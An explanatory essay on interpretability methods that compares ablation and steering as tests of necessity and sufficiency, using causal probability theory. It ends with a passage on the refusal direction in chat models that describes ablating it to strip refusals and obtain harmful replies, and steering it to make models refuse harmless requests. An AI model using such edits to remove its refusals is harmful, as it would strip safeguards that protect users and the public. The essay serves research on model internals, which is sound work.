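# Ablation and steering tests run on different prompts: what they show about necessity and sufficiency

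## What ablation and steering test, and why the prompts matter

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. Two of its standard experiments on language models are ablation, which removes the contribution of some part of the model as it runs, and steering, which adds to that contribution. When ablation makes a behavior disappear and steering makes it appear, papers often conclude that the part is "necessary and sufficient" for the behavior. But researchers usually run the two experiments on different prompts, and whether the results can be combined into a single claim depends on how the prompts differ.

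### Activations, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that a token's vector after a layer equals its vector before the layer plus the outputs of the two modules. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because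 it is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution or add another, then run the rest of the model as usual.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions, which combine many numbers in the vector, rather than single neurons. The most common method is difference of means. Researchers run the model on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting direction points toward the behavior, but also toward anything else that distinguishes the two groups of prompts. The studies listed in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) differ in whether they take activations from the prompt, the answer, or both, and in whether they use the last token or the average over all tokens.

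A sparse autoencoder provides another kind of target. It is a separate, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary of directions. Latent *j* has a fixed direction d_j and a strength z_j, which is zero on most tokens.

The component is the part of the model under test, which can be an attention head, a direction, a latent, or a set of these. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses "component" only for places where computation happens, such as attention heads, and calls directions and latents "features". The behavior is the output pattern that the component is supposed to explain, defined by a population of prompts and a rule for scoring the outputs. A slice is a subset of those prompts, such as the health questions among all the questions people ask an assistant.

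### The two edits

Let h be an activation and v a direction scaled to length one. Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Steering adds a multiple of v, where the number α sets the strength:

h′ = h + α v

Ablating a latent sets z_j to zero, which removes z_j d_j from the activation if the researcher leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Steering adds α d_j to the activation.

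The size of an ablation depends on the prompt, whereas the researcher chooses the size of a steering edit. Suppose a prompt gives h = (3, 4), and let v = (1, 0). Ablation removes the 3 and gives (0, 4), while steering with α = 5 gives (8, 4). On a prompt with h = (0, 4), ablation would change nothing, but steering would still add 5.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider replacing an activation with its average over a dataset slightly more principled than setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning in the model. They recommend activation patching, or copying in the activation from a run on a similar prompt, over either method.

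### Why researchers read removal as necessity and induction as sufficiency

A component seems necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior vanish, and sufficient if adding it makes the behavior appear. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) likewise say that steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to induce a behavior, and that ablation provides complementary evidence that it is necessary.

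Neuroscientists use the same reasoning. They activate a circuit to test whether it can drive a behavior, and inhibit it to test whether the behavior depends on it (*Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*). Brain mappers once hoped that lesion and activation studies together would identify the necessary and sufficient region for each task. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* explains that they had to revise that hope because different neural systems can produce the same behavior. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that a researcher who relied on those studies could have missed that activating the region may be enough to trigger retrieval. On this view, a finding of "not necessary" means only that the region is dispensable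 under specific conditions.

Zhao places similar conditions on claims about language models: "Ablation suggests necessity on a distribution; steering suggests sufficiency in a context." These conditions are easy to leave out. In an appendix of definitions, Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if removing it makes the behavior disappear, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. They don't mention a set of prompts in either definition.

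The scoring formulas in the same survey do specify one, and both formulas use it. The necessity score is the fraction of the model's performance on the behavior that is lost when the component is ablated. The sufficiency score is the fraction that remains when a researcher replaces the activations of everything *except* the component with reference values. This sense of "sufficient" differs from the one in steering experiments. A high score means that the component can produce the behavior more or less by itself on prompts where the behavior already occurs, whereas successful steering means that the component can trigger the behavior on a prompt that would not otherwise have produced it, while the rest of the model runs normally. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to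 different quantities and different kinds of intervention from one paper to the next; the same is probably true of "sufficient".

Removing and restoring a component can also give different results on the same pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with logic gates. If either of two components can produce a behavior alone, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behavior back. If the behavior requires both, removing either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Disagreement between the two tests therefore doesn't by itself mean that anything went wrong.

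### Why the two tests start from different prompts

For example, an assistant might sometimes advise users to consult a professional. That advice is the behavior being tested, and the population is everything users might ask. A judge model scores each reply yes or no for whether it contains the advice. A researcher computes a direction v by subtracting the mean activation on cooking questions from the mean activation on health questions, then runs two tests.

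| Test | Prompts | Advice before the edit | Advice after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: ablate v | 100 health questions | 90 | 9 |
| Sufficiency: steer with v | 100 cooking questions | 2 | 51 |

The researcher could not have swapped the prompt sets, because ablation can only remove a behavior that occurs and steering can only induce one that is absent. Ablating v on the cooking questions could have removed at most two cases of advice, and steering on the health questions could have added at most ten. The formal counterparts in causal theory, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, also start from different cases. Wang and colleagues build this requirement into their evaluation by using additive steering on prompts that do not normally elicit the behavior and ablation on prompts that do.

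A behavior's base rate is how often it occurs on a prompt set with no intervention. Here it is 90 percent for the health questions and 2 percent for the cooking questions. Base rates limit what any edit can show. A floor effect occurs when the rate starts so low that it can hardly fall, and a ceiling effect occurs when it starts so high that it can hardly rise. These limits can distort comparisons considerably. In *FlowEval* (2026), a study of how much adaptation robot-control models need, controlling for each task's starting success rate shrank the associations under study by about 45 percent in one model.

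One correction is to divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) does this for gains from training, dividing the rise by one minus the starting rate. For the invented assistant, steering raised the rate by 49 of the 98 available points, or 0.50. For ablation, the fall is divided by the starting rate, which is how Barez and colleagues compute their necessity score. Here the fall was 81 of 90 points, or 0.90. The correction puts both results on a scale from zero to one, but one result still comes from cooking questions and the other from health questions.

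Base rates are estimates, and they depend on who does the scoring. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which studies behaviors that models pick up from finetuning, samples four responses per prompt from the untuned model, averages the judge's scores, and computes a 95 percent confidence interval by resampling first the prompts and then the responses. A dataset counts as eliciting a behavior only if the finetuned model scores above the upper end of that interval. The study's two judges gave different thresholds, so each score is compared only with the threshold from the same judge. If a steering experiment measures its base rate by one rule and its result by another, a difference in scoring could be mistaken for an effect of steering.

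### When the prompt sets differ by more than they must

The ablation prompts have to show the behavior, and the steering prompts have to lack it. In many published experiments, the two sets also differ in many other ways, as health questions and cooking questions do. A split-prompt design is a study whose necessity and sufficiency tests use different, unmatched prompt sets. The alternative is a matched pair, two prompts that are alike except for the factor that makes the behavior occur in one and not in the other. For example, "My knee has hurt for two months, what should I do?" and "My knee hurt for a minute yesterday, what should I do?" might be a matched pair if the assistant recommends a doctor only in response to the first.

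The extra differences matter because they let several explanations fit the same results. Perhaps v represents a decision to send the user to an expert, or perhaps only that the topic is health. If it represents the topic, ablation removes the advice by removing the topic from the activations, and steering adds the advice by making a question about boiled eggs resemble a medical one. Both explanations fit the numbers in the table. Legal questions, which neither test included, could distinguish them, because the assistant answers those by saying to see a lawyer. Ablating v should suppress that advice if v represents the decision, but not if it represents the topic.

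Topic is the easiest such difference to spot, but format and the reason for the behavior can also vary. The health questions may be long messages from worried people, and the cooking questions one-line commands. An assistant might recommend a professional because a symptom sounds dangerous, or because the company running it has instructed it to refer every customer to one. The same sentence in the reply could then depend on different components.

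The scoring rule can also differ between the tests. Suppose the ablation test searches replies for the words "consult a doctor", while the steering test uses a judge that accepts any suggestion to seek help. If the ablated model switches to "get that looked at", the ablation test will wrongly count the behavior as removed. An intervention can also change which replies are scored, even when the rule stays the same. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured how often a model followed the text in its prompt over its own memory, and counted only the replies that clearly did one or the other. Steering changed how many replies were clear, and therefore which items counted. Fixing the set of items before the intervention roughly quadrupled one estimated effect, from −0.040 to −0.162.

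A paper on the invented assistant would very likely report that v is necessary and sufficient for advice to consult a professional. Joshi and colleagues hold that interventions support claims about how an edit affects a chosen metric over a set of prompts. By that standard, the researcher has found that removing v suppresses the advice on health questions and that adding v produces it on about half of cooking questions. Both findings may be sound, but combining them into one claim about "the advice" assumes that both tests measured the same behavior, which the experiment didn't check.

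### Differences in the edits themselves

Even on the same prompts, the two tests may not be comparable because the interventions differ. Wang and colleagues steer with the layer and strength that worked best on a validation set, but by default they ablate across the middle third of the model's layers. Researchers tend to ablate at many layers because, after ablation at only one, later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream. But this means the steering result is the best of many settings, while the ablation result comes from a single default.

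The two tests can also act on different tokens. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), ablation sets a latent to zero at every position except the first, while steering changes it only at the prompt's final position, by a quarter of its standard deviation there. Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that the steering strength α can push a component well outside its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs, where its effects may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies a more demanding check by testing whether steering still works when its size matches the activation change between two matched prompts.

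These differences make the gap between 0.90 and 0.50 in the invented example hard to interpret. The advice may be harder to elicit on cooking questions for reasons unrelated to v. The steering edit may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer. Or v may really be more necessary than sufficient, as when a behavior requires two components at once. Editing the same layers and tokens in both tests, and setting α so that steering adds about as much of v as ablation removes, would make the edit a much less likely explanation. Distinguishing the other two explanations requires better-matched prompts.

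## When two separate tests support one claim of necessity and sufficiency

Matching the prompts more closely is one way to make the two tests comparable. Causal theory also allows entirely different prompts, if each set is a fair sample of its own part of one population. Lawyers and epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, defined three quantities for such questions and showed how they relate to each other and to experimental data.

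### Three probabilities

Let X be whether a cause is present and Y whether an effect occurs. Tian and Pearl write x when the cause is present and x′ when it is absent, and y when the effect occurs and y′ when it does not. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x means the effect would occur if someone made the cause present, and y′_x′ means it would not occur if someone made the cause absent. For a language model, X can be whether a component is on for a given prompt, and Y whether the behavior occurs.

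The probability of necessity is

PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y)

Among prompts where the component is on and the behavior occurs, PN is the share on which the behavior would disappear if the component were off. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(y_x | x′, y′)

Among prompts where the component is off and the behavior is absent, PS is the share on which the behavior would appear if the component were on. The probability of necessity and sufficiency has no condition:

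PNS = P(y_x, y′_x′)

It is the share of all prompts on which the behavior occurs when the component is on and does not occur when the component is off.

PN and PS are useful for different practical questions. In a lawsuit, the exposure and the injury are usually well established, so the plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the exposure. PN measures how likely that is. A policy maker who wants to know how dangerous the same exposure would be for healthy people needs PS. Tian and Pearl describe PS as a measure of whether some active process can produce the effect, while PN depends on the absence of other processes that could explain it. PS can therefore be high even when many other causes could explain the effect.

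### How the two tests add up

A simple equation connects the three quantities, though none of them determines the others. We can derive it by sorting every prompt in the population into one of four cells, according to what the unedited model does, and then applying a rule called consistency. Under this rule, setting the component to on changes nothing if it is already on, and likewise for off.

| Cell | What consistency implies | Share responding both ways |
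|---|---|---|
| Component on, behavior occurs (x, y) | y_x is already true | PN |
| Component off, behavior absent (x′, y′) | y′_x′ is already true | PS |
| Component on, behavior absent (x, y′) | y_x is false | 0 |
| Component off, behavior occurs (x′, y) | y′_x′ is false | 0 |

In the top row, only switching the component off remains to be tried, and the behavior disappears on a share PN of those prompts. In the next row, only switching it on remains, and the behavior appears on a share PS. Prompts in the other two cells have already failed one half of the requirement. Weighting each cell by its size gives Tian and Pearl's Lemma 1:

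PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

Running ablation and steering on different prompts is not a flaw in itself, because the equation uses PN from one cell and PS from another, and no prompt is in both. But the ablation prompts have to represent all the prompts in the population where the component is on and the behavior occurs, and the steering prompts have to represent all those where the component is off and the behavior does not occur. The researcher also needs the sizes of the two cells, and can estimate them by running the unedited model on a sample of the whole population.

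The invented assistant from the previous section meets these conditions for one narrow population. Suppose that users ask only health and cooking questions, in equal numbers, and that v is on for every health question and off for every cooking question. Health questions that get the advice then make up 45 percent of the population, and cooking questions that don't get it make up 49 percent. If neither edit had side effects on the other questions, PN is 0.90 and PS is 0.50, so

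PNS = 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.65

This result is sound for health and cooking questions, but not for a wider claim about "the advice to consult a professional". Under the wider claim, the cell where that advice occurs also contains legal questions, tax questions and any others that lead the assistant to recommend an expert, and the experiment sampled none of these. The other cell also expands to include requests for code or poems, on which steering might work better or worse than on recipes.

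The weights can also leave one test with almost no effect on PNS. If a behavior occurs on 1 percent of prompts, PN contributes at most 0.01 to PNS. A component that is off on the other 99 percent and has a PS of 0.9 would have a PNS of about 0.89 even if removing it never stopped the behavior. For rare behaviors, reporting PN and PS separately, with the population of prompts used for each, is much more informative.

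### A behavior with a second cause

Suppose that a behavior Y occurs when A and B are both on, or when C is on:

Y = (A and B) or C

In the assistant, C might represent a symptom that sounds dangerous, A an instruction from the company to refer customers to a professional, and B a topic that the instruction covers. If each is on half the time, independently of the others, the eight possible combinations are equally likely.

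| Combinations | Number (of 8) | Unedited | C switched off | C switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on, A and B both on | 1 | Y | Y | Y |
| C on, A and B not both on | 3 | Y | no Y | Y |
| C off, A and B both on | 1 | Y | Y | Y |
| C off, A and B not both on | 3 | no Y | no Y | Y |

The three probabilities for C can be found by counting combinations. C is on in four combinations, all of which show the behavior, and switching C off removes it in three, so PN = 0.75. C and the behavior are both absent in three combinations, and switching C on produces the behavior in all three, so PS = 1. In six of the eight combinations, the behavior would occur with C on and would not occur with C off, so PNS = 0.75. Lemma 1 gives the same PNS: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.75.

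A researcher who chooses ablation prompts by whether the behavior occurs, without checking whether C is on, would get a lower figure than PN. Y occurs in five combinations, and switching C off removes it in three, which is 60 percent. The figure is lower because the sample includes the combination where C is already off and A and B produce Y without it. Both figures are correct: 0.75 is the necessity of C where C is on, and 0.60 is the share of all occurrences that depend on C.

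Suppose the researcher's prompts include none where A and B are both on, perhaps because the dataset consists of bare questions with no instructions from a company. Switching C off then removes the behavior in all three remaining combinations, so C looks responsible for all of the behavior rather than 60 percent of it.

The sufficiency test can't expose the mistake. It has to start from prompts where the behavior is absent, and the behavior is present whenever A and B are both on. Every possible steering prompt therefore comes from the bottom row of the table, inside the slice where A and B are not both on. Adding more steering prompts, or more varied ones, wouldn't change this. The researcher would report 100 percent on both tests, and the steering result would seem to confirm the ablation result even though it could not have contradicted it. Only ablation prompts on which the other cause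 operates could reveal the mistake.

### How much a slice can inflate the result

The size of this error depends on how much of the behavior the slice contains. Let w be the slice's share of all cases of the behavior, s the fraction that ablation removes inside the slice, and r the fraction that it removes elsewhere. The overall fraction is a weighted average:

overall = w · s + (1 − w) · r

If ablation removes 96 percent of the behavior in a slice that holds 40 percent of the cases, and 5 percent elsewhere, the overall figure is 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.414, or about 41 percent. Reporting 96 percent for the whole behavior would overstate the effect by 55 percentage points. In general, the overstatement is (1 − w)(s − r), where w is the slice's share of the cases, and s and r are the fractions of the behavior that ablation removes inside and outside the slice. The overstatement is zero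 if the slice covers every case or if ablation works equally well inside and outside it.

The weight w is the slice's share of the *cases of the behavior*, which can be quite different from its share of prompts. If the behavior occurs on 80 percent of 1,000 prompts in the slice and on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts outside it, there are 800 cases inside and 1,200 outside. So w is 40 percent, even though the slice has only 25 percent of the prompts.

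If nobody has tested the remaining cases, r could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall figure for the same slice could be anywhere from 38 to 98 percent. A researcher who knows w can calculate this range without another experiment. Steering results average in the same way, except that the weight is the slice's share of the prompts where the behavior is absent.

### What two rates on the same prompts can show

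A researcher can also avoid splitting the prompts at all. The method is to take one sample of prompts, whether or not the behavior occurs on them, and measure how often it occurs with the component on for all of them, P(y_x), and with the component off for all of them, P(y_x′). These two rates don't determine PNS, but Tian and Pearl proved that they limit it:

max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), 1 − P(y_x′)]

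If the behavior occurs on 90 percent of prompts with the component on and 10 percent with it off, PNS is between 0.80 and 0.90. The exact value depends on how many prompts respond backwards, showing the behavior only when the component is off. Each backward prompt offsets one that responds in the expected way, so PNS equals the difference between the two rates plus the fraction of prompts that are backward. If there are no backward prompts, a condition known as monotonicity, PNS is 0.80. At most 10 percent of prompts can be backward, because the behavior occurs on only 10 percent with the component off. If all of those are backward, PNS is 0.90.

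Results from the unedited model can narrow the range. PNS can't exceed the difference between the two rates plus the share of prompts where either the component or the behavior is present without the other. If that share is 4 percent, the upper limit in this example falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The range is much wider when the rates are less extreme. With rates of 60 percent and 40 percent, the two experiments alone allow any PNS from 0.20 to 0.60.

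The two rates may come from different random samples, as long as both samples come from the same population. A split-prompt design doesn't meet this condition. In the invented study, the rate with v on (51 percent) came from cooking questions and the rate with v off (9 percent) from health questions. Subtracting one from the other would mix the effect of v with the difference between the topics. To use the bounds, the researcher would also have to steer with v on the health questions and ablate it on the cooking questions. These runs would supply the missing rates, even though they seem pointless when there is so little behavior left to add or remove.

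Li, Mao and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), calculated how many samples such estimates need for a margin of error of at most 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. For a term in the bounds that is a single rate, 385 experimental and 385 observational samples are enough. A difference between two rates needs 1,537 of each, and the longest term, which combines four probabilities, needs 6,147 of each. These figures are for the worst case, when rates are near 50 percent. After running simulations, Li, Mao and Pearl suggested 1,537 as a practical choice. That is a modest number of runs for a language model, but many more than the 100 prompts per test in the invented study.

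### "On" has to mean the same thing in both tests

All of this treats the component as either on or off, but real components take a range of values. In the necessity test, "on" means the value the component had when the behavior occurred, while in the sufficiency test it means the value that steering produces. Lemma 1 connects the tests only if these values are the same, because its derivation assumes that setting a component to "on" changes nothing when it is already on.

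Strong steering violates that assumption. In the previous section's example, one prompt had a value of 3 along v, and steering with α = 5 raised another prompt from 0 to 5. Ablating the first prompt tests whether the behavior needs a value of 3, while steering the second tests whether a value of 5 can produce it. If 5 is enough and 3 is not, the component is sufficient only at a strength that the model may never reach by itself. PN and PS are then probabilities for two different causes, and their sum has no clear meaning.

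The meaning of "off" can shift in the same way. Ablation sets the component to zero, but the component's usual value on prompts without the behavior might be −2 or 1. Zero may then be a value that neither kind of prompt normally produces.

Consistency also suggests an easy check. The researcher takes prompts where the behavior already occurs and sets the component to the value used for steering. If the replies change noticeably, that value isn't the "on" of the necessity test. The researcher can check "off" in the same way, by setting the component to its ablated value on prompts that lack the behavior. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using matched prompts and copying natural values from one to the other.

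### Circuits in which removal and restoration disagree

Two tests can give different results even when the prompts are matched and "on" and "off" have fixed meanings. Heimersheim and Nanda use a clean prompt that produces the behavior and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. Removal, which they call noising, copies a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behavior. Installation, which they call denoising, copies the clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior.

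In their logic gates from the previous section, A and B feed a third component, C, which alone connects to the output. If C needs both inputs (an AND circuit), removal identifies all three components, while installation identifies only C. The results are reversed if either input is enough (an OR circuit).

In Tian and Pearl's terms, A has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0 in the AND circuit, and a PN of 0 and a PS of 1 in the OR circuit. If half the prompts are clean and half are corrupted, PNS is 0.5 in both. PNS therefore can't distinguish two circuits that work in opposite ways, which is another reason to report PN and PS separately.

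Whether a component tests as necessary or sufficient also depends on what the corrupted prompt changes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, removal shows that both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary, while installation shows that only the neuron is sufficient. The neuron is enough by itself because its clean value already reflects everything upstream of it. If the corrupted prompt instead replaces only "Nobel", installing the head's output would supply the missing information, and the same head would count as sufficient.

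Both AND and OR circuits can occur in real models. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND. Backup heads, which take over a task when another head is disabled, behave like an OR. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the backup is usually incomplete, and cite one study in which it made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. Removing the original head would then reveal only about 30 percent of its contribution.

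Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this disagreement to classify connections. They add a third type, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share to the output. They prove that removal and installation both recover complete ADDER gates, but only removal recovers complete AND gates and only installation recovers complete OR gates. Connections that only removal finds therefore belong to AND gates, those that only installation finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDERs. In the models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task required. The two searches must be equally strict, because a stricter one misses some ADDER connections, which then look like AND or OR.

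*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) shows how large the gap can be in models that process both images and text. Huang and Wang gave a model pictures of national flags and asked for the country's capital. They paired each flag with a plain grey image and kept only the cases where the model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly with the grey image. For the necessity test, they replaced the components related to the country in the flag run with their values from the grey run. For the sufficiency test, they replaced those components in the grey run with their values from the flag run. They counted how often the same example passed both tests.

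With the largest set of directions, installing the country components recovered about 85 percent of the answers, but they were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent of the examples. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answers, which would make this an OR pattern. The tests agreed much better when the edits targeted components related to the capital itself. With the broader sets of directions, most examples that passed the necessity test also passed the sufficiency test. Huang and Wang repeated the country experiment on nine models from three families. In every model, the share of examples passing both tests was lower than the share passing the sufficiency test, and in each family the larger models depended less on the country components.

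The joint rate is stricter than the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), since both the flag run and the grey run have to respond. If we pooled the two kinds of run into one population, Lemma 1 would give a PNS of at least 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.50. That figure would make the components look moderately necessary and moderately sufficient, although they were often sufficient and seldom necessary.

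### Can anyone check a counterfactual claim?

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) concerns what would happen on the same prompt under two incompatible interventions. Tian and Pearl write that this joint event "can never be observed", because nobody can both expose a patient to a chemical and not expose them. They therefore needed bounds on PNS. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, calling a counterfactual quantity "realizable" if physical operations can produce samples of it, including how different outcomes for the same unit depend on each other.

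Joshi and colleagues think that language models face much the same limit. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs that can be illustrated with refusal. On the lowest rung, association, a researcher asks whether certain activations predict that the model will refuse. On the next, intervention, the researcher asks whether changing the activations changes how often it refuses. On the top rung, the counterfactual, the researcher takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change to the activations would have caused a refusal. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung, since it means that for a specific input, ablating the component would have changed the output. They consider such claims largely unverifiable "without controlled supervision".

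Joshi and colleagues rate activation patching as interventional rather than counterfactual because a counterfactual takes three steps and patching performs only one. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first has to infer the hidden factors behind the original run (abduction), then change the activation (action), then work out the result with those factors held fixed (prediction). Patching performs only the action, without a structural model for the other two steps.

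This seems too pessimistic for the simplest case. A language model's prompt and weights determine every activation, and the researcher has both, whereas some of the factors that affect a patient are hidden. The first step therefore requires no inference, and the third consists of running the rest of the network. The only other source of variation is the random choice of each output token, which the researcher can turn off by setting the temperature to zero. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows that a model at temperature zero can be treated as a function, so running it on a different prompt gives exactly the output it would have produced for that prompt. In practice this holds at least approximately. Beckers considers only changes to the prompt, but the argument extends to edited activations, since an edit replaces one step in a known series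 of calculations.

A researcher can run the same prompt with the component on and with it off, and compare the outcomes. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is then the share of prompts on which the behavior appears only with the component on. Bounds on PNS are needed only when a paper reports rates without individual results. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when patching matches a true counterfactual, but it very probably does for a specified edit on a specified prompt at temperature zero.

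With random sampling the answer is less definite. Suppose that on one prompt the model gives the advice 90 percent of the time with the component on and 10 percent of the time with it off. The probability that the same run would give the advice with the component on but not with it off depends on how the sampler uses random numbers. If the two runs draw their random numbers independently, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they share a random number and the sampler lists the possible tokens in a fixed order, it is 0.80 for a reply of one token with two options. If the sampler reversed the order whenever the component was off, it would be 0.90. All three fit the observed rates. Beckers gives an example in which the counterfactual probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1 given the rates, until someone specifies how the randomness works. Beckers recommends treating the sampling as truly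 random, in which case the first run carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced, and repeated runs on that prompt are enough. For interpretability, comparing the two rates for each prompt is usually enough, and it avoids having to decide what the same run would have done.

Rerunning also leaves open what a researcher should hold fixed. When an ablated head's backup takes over, the rerun correctly shows that the behavior survives, but not how much the head contributed while it was working. Measuring that contribution requires keeping the backup at its original value, which is a different intervention with a different answer. Joshi and colleagues are right that a necessity claim is incomplete unless someone makes this choice explicitly.

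A successful rerun also doesn't show that the component is the only one that would have worked, or that it represents what its label suggests. In the invented study, v could still represent only the topic. Each rerun also settles the question only for its own prompt. Running a hundred health questions both ways gives a hundred counterfactuals about health questions. Whether these generalize to all the advice the assistant gives depends on how the researcher chose the questions.

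## The refusal direction: removal on harmful requests, induction on harmless ones

The best-known split-prompt claim is about refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that they called "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Other groups have since tested what the direction represents and which refusals depend on it, and their results support a narrower claim.

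### How the two tests differed

Arditi and colleagues computed differences of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions to get candidate directions for each model. To choose one, they ran both tests on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept only candidates that induced refusal when added and that hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions when ablated, so every chosen direction had already passed a small version of the steering test. The final tests used new instructions, so the results aren't circular. But they show only that a direction with both properties exists. Finding both properties in a direction chosen on other grounds would have been a stronger result. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

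The final tests differed in more than their prompts:

| | Necessity test (ablation) | Sufficiency test (steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark | 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset |
| Before the edit | Models refused nearly all | Models rarely refused |
| Layers edited | All | One |
| Tokens edited | All | All |
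| Size of the edit | Whatever the activation has along the direction | The average difference between harmful and harmless instructions |
| Scores | Refusal phrases, and a safety rating of the reply | Refusal phrases only |

The refusal score was 1 if the reply contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", anywhere, so a reply that began "I cannot recommend yoga enough" would have counted as a refusal. For the ablation test, a second model also judged whether each reply was safe, which showed whether the edited model had complied or had only dropped the usual apology. This check would not have worked in the steering test, because a reply to a harmless request is safe whether the model answers or declines. A judge that decided whether the model had declined would have worked for both tests.

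The difference in layers can also change the result. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied activations between matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, adding the harmful content raised the model's internal refusal signal by 0.142, but removing it changed the signal by only −0.014, indistinguishable from zero. Removal had a consistent effect below layer 15, which suggests that refusal was already determined before layer 16. A researcher who tested only layer 16 might have concluded that the harmful content was sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Arditi and colleagues avoided this risk by ablating at every layer, but as a result their ablation test edits the whole network while their steering test edits one layer.

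### What each result supports

On harmful requests that a model would otherwise refuse, ablating the direction lowered the rate of refusal and led to unsafe replies. Arditi and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so each comparison shows what the same model would write for the same prompt with and without the direction. Ablation changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics little, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in every family's largest model. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss, so the direction may affect how a model handles such topics even when it doesn't refuse.

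The ablation result also depended on the rest of the prompt. The main test used requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Arditi and colleagues also tested the ablated models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a similar benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt. They measured how often the reply contained the harmful content.

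| Ablated model | Harmful replies without system prompt | Harmful replies with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |

In the larger Llama-2 model, the ablation almost stopped working with the default system prompt present. The direction was therefore much less necessary for Llama-2's refusals under those instructions than the main test suggests. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Arditi and colleagues found that this difference in wording didn't fully explain the results, and suggested that the model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

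In the steering tests, adding the direction was enough to make the models refuse ordinary harmless requests, but the strength of the effect varied greatly. Arditi and colleagues measured the log-odds that the reply would start like a refusal, where zero means an even chance, on the 32 harmless instructions they used when choosing the direction. The direction counts as sufficient in both Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, although the average was 7.68 in the 8B model, which is near certainty, and only 0.13 in the 70B model, a probability of about 53 percent.

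One steered reply also raises a question about what the direction represents. When Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for three benefits of yoga, the steered model refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding the direction might have made the model treat yoga as dangerous and therefore refuse. Or it might have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then gave the reason that usually accompanies one.

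### Refusals that neither test included

A request can be harmful or harmless, and a model can refuse it or comply. The tests covered two of the four combinations:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
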